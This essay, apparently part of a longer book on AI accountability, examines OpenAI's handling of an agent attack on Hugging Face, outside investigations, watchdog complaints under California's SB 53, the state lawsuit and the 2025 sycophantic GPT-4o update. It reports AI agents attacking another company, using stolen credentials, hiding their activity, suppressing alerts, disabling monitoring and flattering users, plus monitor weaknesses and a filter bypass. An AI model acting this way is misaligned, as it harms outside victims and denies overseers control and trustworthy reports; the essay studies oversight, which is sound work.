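A government can also demand documents, though it may not get much. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has tested this accusation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

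### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside investigators can learn things that no published document contains. On July 29, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They describe their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

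The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed a day earlier for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the attack. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own inquiry and planned remedies were adequate, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

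OpenAI planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents had done and thought. It had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had picked these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board where the attackers coordinated.

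To check how complete this was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The extra visits also let them correct mistakes. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a project.

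The investigators depended on OpenAI for a good deal. They couldn't question the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries contained mistakes and tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, GPT‑5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious.

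OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. But the investigators could tell readers whether a redaction mattered, and they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied free computing worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

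The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack, which outsiders would have struggled to work out from Hugging Face's side alone. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but not that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the investigation didn't cover that. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after an American air crash and publish its findings without the airline's permission.

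METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another exercise that summer, under which they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each organization tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

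### Employee-level access

Altman pledged employee-level access on September 12 to match a promise by Anthropic. An employee can usually read internal discussions, ask colleagues awkward questions and follow up on surprising answers. Mother Jones reports that in October METR said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

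The agreements of November 16 set narrower tasks. Apollo Research is to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any such attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities within that limit. OpenAI admits this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models the company uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

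The rules on interviews may matter more than the choice of topics. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Under the same rule, if an engineer at Heron's developer thought a colleague had quietly dropped the worst test runs, her employer would have to know she wanted to talk before she could explain why.

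Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

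OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use an existing process to get official statements about what they learn informally.

The critics are right that this isn't what Altman pledged. An employee who couldn't read internal messages and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would struggle to do the job. But these are the first agreements, and they give outsiders access that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. OpenAI says it plans a second, broader study with METR and a longer one with Transluce in early 2027. If those studies have the same restrictions on interviews, it will be much harder to describe the restrictions as a cautious start.

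### Whistleblowers and the three dismissals

Employees can tell outsiders what a company hasn't agreed to disclose, but the law protects them only in part. Under California's SB 53, staff who work on catastrophic risks may report a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and the developer may not punish them for it. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law's whistleblower section doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

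On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave this reason only verbally and didn't specify which statements it meant or when he had made them. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

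Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter described by Scripps News, the three wrote that he had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They sent the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8, and warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

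OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, partly through disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Its security team had asked them in September to unlock their personal phones. The inquiry reportedly began after an article about Astra described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. The three deny breaking any rules.

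OpenAI didn't name the information, the recipient or the policy in its statement, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone leaked anything. The use of disappearing messages doesn't prove a leak, since people use them both to conceal leaks and as an ordinary precaution. Greenblatt had recently worked inside OpenAI as one of the investigators, so telling him some things was presumably part of Korbak's job. The researchers may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because they were troublesome. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask an independent lawyer to read any surviving messages and publish a short finding on whether they contained confidential designs.

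The uncertainty does some harm even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of remark Korbak lost his job over may decide to tell an assessor as little as possible.

### What disclosure can cost

Some secrecy protects the public, since details of how to get round Heron's filter would help criminals. Giving outside evaluators access also creates risks. OpenAI has said that two of the tests that led to incidents with its models in 2026 took place outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access to make its tests realistic, while Irregular, a security firm, gave them access by mistake. METR also had two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. These risks are good reasons to control devices and test environments,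 but they are hardly a reason to stop an assessor from talking privately with an engineer.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same design can matter both commercially and for safety. Rivals want to know how a design like Astra's improves performance, while outsiders concerned with safety need to know whether it hides the reasoning that monitors rely on. A developer could disclose the safety information without revealing how the design improves performance, for example by publishing how often its monitors catch deliberately planted misbehaviour under the old and new designs.

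The philosopher Onora O'Neill has warned that people who must justify themselves in public may hide their real reasons and invent more presentable ones. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on this warning and argues that something worse can happen when experts stop acting on reasons that outsiders can't follow. Much of what experts know comes from long experience, and outsiders may not understand it even when experts explain it honestly.

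Suppose an experienced tester wants to delay Heron's release because it seems to keep stopping just short of success, which looks odd to her. She suspects sandbagging but can't yet prove it. Her manager knows that reporters will ask why the company delayed a model that scored 70%, below the 75% threshold. If he releases Heron because the score is easier to defend than her suspicion, the need to justify the decision publicly has made it worse.

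But a manager could use "expert judgement" to excuse releasing a model that had failed its tests. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and thinks people have to compromise between this benefit and the damage to expertise. For AI, I think the compromise should depend on whether the hunch favours releasing a model or delaying it. A company could let a tester delay a release for a few weeks on a suspicion she can't fully explain, but release a model only after giving reasons that others can check. This would delay some harmless models, but that is usually easier to put right than releasing a dangerous one, and the company has a commercial reason to keep delays short.

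### When candour draws the most criticism

Disclosure can also hurt the company that discloses. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times. He would have had less evidence to cite against a company that had never looked for such incidents.

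Suppose Heron's developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 and publishes all 80. A rival has 200, detects 40 and publishes 20. A newspaper that ranks companies by published incidents will call the rival four times safer, although it had twice as many incidents. The rival's managers will conclude that they benefit from looking less hard for incidents and publishing fewer of them.

The newspaper could compare the companies more accurately if each one reported how well its monitoring works. Suppose testers plant misbehaviour for the monitors to find, and the monitors catch 80% of it at Heron's developer and 20% at the rival. Dividing the number of incidents each company detected by its catch rate gives estimates of about 100 and 200 incidents, which rank the companies correctly. This assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to catch as planted misbehaviour, and that companies publish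 everything they detect. If the rival still published only 20 incidents, its estimate would fall to 100, and the two companies would look equally safe.

METR has tried to reward openness. When it evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR (2026) called it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. That inference was reasonable but not very safe. About two weeks later, copies of the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers also told METR's investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

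METR's investigators felt a related pressure. To their credit, they disclosed that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but any evaluator who needs an invitation is likely to be somewhat gentler than one who doesn't.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that openness can benefit a developer. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In 1932 a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A developer that documents careful work can therefore defend itself better after an accident. This argument is persuasive for companies whose records show that they dealt with the dangers they found,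 but a company that knowingly released a dangerous model still has good reason to keep its records private.

Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Regulators could similarly waive penalties for AI developers that promptly report incidents, except reckless ones. Requiring every large developer to report the same kinds of incident would help more, because staying silent would then break the law instead of giving a developer an advantage.

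### Disclosure to people who can follow it

When information isn't safe to publish, a developer can share it with a qualified intermediary. This partly answers Nguyen, because a specialist may understand the tester's worry about Heron even if the public wouldn't. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the organisation AVERI in January 2026. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for the work of such intermediaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A label giving the level would let readers distinguish six days of visits from a permanent presence.

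METR has already tried an arrangement that doesn't depend on a release date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could include in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Outsiders could then learn about dangers from models that no customer has seen, but only as much as the developers allow.

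Relying on an intermediary still requires trust. The legislator who couldn't judge Heron's testers now has to judge the people checking them, including what interests they have. Some American legislators want to require independent security audits for the most powerful models. If a public body also chose the auditor, the auditor wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the company to be hired again.

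An auditor of that kind could help settle whether an ordinary criminal could get past Heron's filter in a weekend. The auditor could give the outside researcher's method to several people with ordinary skills, let them try it on the real system for two days, and publish how many succeeded. Nobody would have to reveal how the attack works, and the legislator could understand the result without knowing anything about filters.

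## What happened when a watchdog said OpenAI had broken its own safety rules?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules and, by doing so, California law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. No independent auditor was responsible for checking whether OpenAI followed its safety framework. The Midas Project checked by reading what the company had published.

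OpenAI had treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that a High model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had not shown this ability.

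Anyone judging this exchange has to work out what the rule required, what the model could do, and how sure OpenAI had to be about the model before relying on the exception.

### What the rule required

Zach Stein-Perlman summarised the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* before the dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex. He read it as requiring security controls for a model rated High in cybersecurity, along with safeguards against misuse before outsiders could use the model and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project read it the same way. But Stein-Perlman added "probably" to the misalignment requirement, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

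OpenAI made that claim in the model's system card, writing that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a High model required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model had High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in later versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher is a vice-president of the Midas Project, so her account comes from one side of the dispute.

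OpenAI's narrower rule is sensible, because a model that can break into computers but loses its way after an hour is unlikely to escape or sabotage research on its own. But OpenAI announced the narrower meaning in the same document as the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, which is hard to dispute, since OpenAI wrote the rule and could have changed it. American courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same principle seems fair here.

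OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous: it checked activity afterwards and couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal use. So if the stricter reading was right, the facts OpenAI described meant that it had broken its framework.

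More precise rules would reduce such arguments but not end them. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later whose rate was 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The limit itself was clear, but xAI and its critics could still disagree about which models it covered.

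### What the model could do

OpenAI had set pass marks on three hacking tests, and GPT‑5.3‑Codex was its first model to meet all three. In simulated networks it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks had no defenders who might have interrupted an attack. The security firm Irregular also gave the model a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none.

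OpenAI therefore rated the model High as a precaution. Sam Altman left out that uncertainty when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). A reader who saw only his post would have thought the finding more certain than it was.

OpenAI had neither a robust test nor a threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests of related abilities, such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

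Some evidence in the system card points the other way. OpenAI wrote that the hacking scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

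None of this establishes that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had the autonomy OpenAI was worried about. Searching software for bugs over many hours, in a test set up by specialists, is easier than planning and hiding an escape. A model can also lead a ranking without reaching a dangerous level, particularly when nobody has defined that level. The Midas Project had no way to measure the model's autonomy. OpenAI's staff had seen far more of the model's work, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they didn't have a validated test either. Outsiders also can't examine the internal experts' reasoning if they are told only that the experts agreed.

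Apollo Research had tested a near-final version of the model for the ability to sabotage AI research. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the previous Codex model, and did better than human specialists. Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage in short tasks inside a sandbox, so the result doesn't show that it would try this on its own or could hide it from monitors. Apollo found low but not zero rates of deceptive behaviour. It also warned that such gains in ability may weaken any safety argument that depends mainly on a model being unable to do harm, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended mainly on that.

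### How much evidence was enough?

OpenAI handled doubt in opposite ways in the same system card. It treated the model as capable of dangerous hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests hadn't shown any. A reader can spot this difference without knowing how to test a model.

Suppose that 40 of 100 models like Heron can work alone for days. A proxy test flags 28 of these 40 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 60. If the test doesn't flag Heron, then Heron belongs to a group of 66 unflagged models, 12 of which have the ability, so the chance that Heron has it falls from 40% to 18%. This result neither shows autonomy nor rules it out. A company will therefore skip the safeguards if it requires them only when tests have shown autonomy, but will put them in place if it requires them until tests have ruled autonomy out.

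OpenAI could defend treating the two abilities differently. Its misalignment scenario requires a model that can hack, can work alone for a long time and is inclined to misbehave, and OpenAI thought its monitoring suggested that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had little such inclination. If Heron had an 18% chance of being autonomous enough, a 50% chance of being a good enough hacker and a 5% chance of being inclined to misbehave, the chance of all three would be about 0.45%, assuming they are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that is better at long tasks is usually a better hacker too. Whether a risk of roughly that size is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be. OpenAI published no such estimate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had weighed the risk or had lacked a good test.

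A company also has a motive to decide that its model lacks a troublesome ability. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His remark is a good reason to want someone other than the developer to confirm that a model lacks an ability, though it doesn't show that OpenAI made unreasonable decisions.

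The Midas Project chose a complaint it could argue. It could instead have attacked the system card's alarming figures about safeguards against misuse. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round one of the main filters. It worked for about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk low enough, partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who got past the filter. A critic would need to know a good deal about that monitoring to say whether OpenAI was right, but only had to read page 29 to notice that OpenAI had described its internal safeguards as inadequate for a safeguards report.

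### The Hugging Face attack and the "Critical" threshold

In July, GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, connects the attack to the February dispute. He said OpenAI had excused GPT‑5.3‑Codex from the safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has" it, "so where are the safeguards now".

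This was a fair question about the July models. OpenAI had already rated GPT‑5.6 High in cybersecurity, and agents that attack another company for days without human direction seem to have long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's own reading of its framework would require the safeguards for any large-scale internal use.

But the attack doesn't prove that GPT‑5.3‑Codex, an older model, had the same ability five months earlier, because AI abilities had been improving quickly. It also doesn't show that following the Midas Project's reading in February would have prevented anything. The models escaped during a test for which OpenAI had removed their usual guardrails, and safeguards for ordinary internal work might not have covered that test. The attack is still a reason not to wait for better autonomy tests before strengthening those safeguards, because what OpenAI had described in February as a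 possible future danger happened before the end of July.

Critics then asked whether the July models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework required OpenAI to halt further development. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

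Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston also thought so on a plain reading, but he noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

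OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after its review. That may have been reasonable, since it had disclosed the attack only a few days earlier. The critics had better evidence of the models' abilities than in February, because everyone could see roughly what the models had done, but the wording of the rule supported their case less clearly. Johnston deserves credit for admitting this while accusing the company.

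In September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, its highest level, and released it as GPT‑6 Astra. But on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had described its early evidence about Astra as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The designation therefore doesn't settle how OpenAI should have rated the models in July.

OpenAI also monitored Astra more strictly than it had monitored GPT‑5.3‑Codex. It said monitors read Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and testing, and set off a security response that could interrupt dangerous activity. In February, its monitors had checked internal use only after the fact.

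### Which document does SB 53 make binding?

News reports differ on whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is legally binding. In February, Nolan described its commitments as binding under California law, but in July she called the framework a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law doesn't name any company's document, so the binding one is whichever the developer publishes to meet that duty. In February that was probably the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. In the reply that Nolan printed, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework required and said it was complying with SB 53, but it didn't say that the framework fell outside the law.

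The newer document took over that role in May. Since then, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework probably hasn't by itself violated the duty to comply, although a misleading public statement about it could still cause legal trouble. Calling the framework voluntary was therefore more accurate in July than it would have been in February.

Gallagher writes that before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. She complains that the compliance document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. A law that holds companies to whatever they write gives them a reason to write less, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find little wrong with a document that made few commitments.

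### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project based its September complaint on OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, and the tier determines the safeguards. The Midas Project said it could find no tiers for the June preview of GPT‑5.6, the full July release, or GPT‑6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report.

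OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it complied with the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most severe risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices align with regulations.

That answer covers cybersecurity reasonably well, because Astra's Critical rating showed readers that OpenAI considered the danger very high. It works less well for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate as a separate category. Astra's system card describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but without a tier, readers can't check whether this monitoring matches what OpenAI had promised for a model at that level. Manipulation has the same problem, since the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. If Heron were unusually good at swaying voters, its tier under the newer framework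 might be the public's only sign of it.

The complaint does not establish whether OpenAI failed to assign the tiers or assigned them without publishing them. If the framework requires only an internal rating, OpenAI may have complied while telling the public very little. The Midas Project can show that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but only OpenAI or someone with access to its records can show whether they were assigned.

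Under SB 53, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Gallagher doubts that this deters anyone, and cites OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A $1 million fine is the same share of that valuation as about 14 cents is of $100,000. A public finding of a violation could cost OpenAI more than the fine if it worried customers or investors.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project could publicise its complaints but couldn't take them to court under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling under SB 53 is publicly known to have followed either complaint.

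### California's lawsuit

After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (City & State PA, 2026). Rob Bonta filed California's suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16.

The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance section of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets lawyers rely on breaches of other statutes. However, the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California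 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

Bonta's deception claim resembles the Midas Project's complaints. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but didn't follow its own internal policies and missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. Investigators can check this by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its internal records, which the Midas Project couldn't see.

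In its nuisance claim, California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of OpenAI's work, much as OpenAI's leaders do when they approve a model. The judge would probably need expert witnesses to explain how likely such escapes were and what safer testing would have involved.

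No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI objects to being singled out and says it has made extensive efforts to understand and fix the problem. According to IBTimes UK, the 80 known incidents are occasions when OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks.

If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count very differently if it found that OpenAI had misled large numbers of customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

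The lawsuit is mainly about the July attack and similar incidents, so a victory for California might not settle whether GPT‑5.3‑Codex needed the disputed safeguards. But the state can seek internal documents. If it obtained the Safety Advisory Group's February assessment of the model's autonomy, a specialist could finally judge whether the evidence supported the exception OpenAI relied on.

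## When has outside pressure changed what AI developers do?

OpenAI rejected both of the Midas Project's complaints. Other critics have had more success with AI developers, sometimes within days. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the record of holding these companies to account is "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. He attributes this to the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear that staff will leave if they decide they are working for the bad guys.

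Pressure on a developer can come from users who notice a fault that testers missed, reporters who embarrass the company, staff who threaten to leave, customers who take their money elsewhere, or legislators who threaten a law. Several of these usually happen at once, so it is hard to tell which one led to a change. The company may also have been about to change anyway.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

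On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing even when they were wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

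OpenAI's tests had given it little warning, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well on the standard test sets and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, but some of the expert testers who try out each new model by talking to it had said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the test results were good.

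Users had also helped to cause the problem. The update added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

So the public liked the flattery in testing and also complained about it. These reactions are compatible because someone pressing thumbs-up is judging one reply, whereas a person who uses the model for a weekend may notice that it has praised every idea they had. Small trials can also miss rare harms. If flattery did serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 20,000 conversations would contain about two such cases, which nobody would be likely to notice among thousands of satisfied users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the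 time, so even at one conversation each, there would be about 50,000 cases a week.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company had been monitoring its own usage data and user feedback, so it might have found the fault without the public complaints. It could also act quickly because the previous version was ready to restore and few users were likely to miss the new one after four days.

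OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more guardrails but said little about how the update had passed the company's checks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", and was delighted when OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. OpenAI may have planned to publish the details all along, since it was still investigating when it wrote the first statement.

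In the longer account, OpenAI also changed a rule about safety decisions. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination to track progress, and a bad result didn't stop a launch by itself. Now it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even small updates. At least the testing seems to have lasted, because the GPT‑5 system card that August reported sycophancy scores. But many users protested when OpenAI retired GPT‑4o, so simply doing what users wanted would not have led to a less flattering model.

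### What departing staff were allowed to say

Reporting changed how OpenAI treated departing employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was often worth more than the rest of their savings.

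Sam Altman replied the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that included such provisions and had his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had told former employees it would not cancel their equity and had released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

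Altman also said that his staff had already been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month. If so, people who left later might have got better terms without the Vox story, but it is much less clear that the company would have written to people who had already signed. The story came out in the same week that two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety work resigned, when the company had particular reason to worry about what its remaining staff thought.

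This changed how the company treated employees but did not change any judgement about a model. It helped outsiders later, because former staff could talk about the company more freely. Current employees gained much less, as OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 showed.

### Sixty parliamentarians and a late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, without a safety report. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the pledge it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to be open about how it assessed the risks of its models. They wanted Google to commit to a timetable for future reports.

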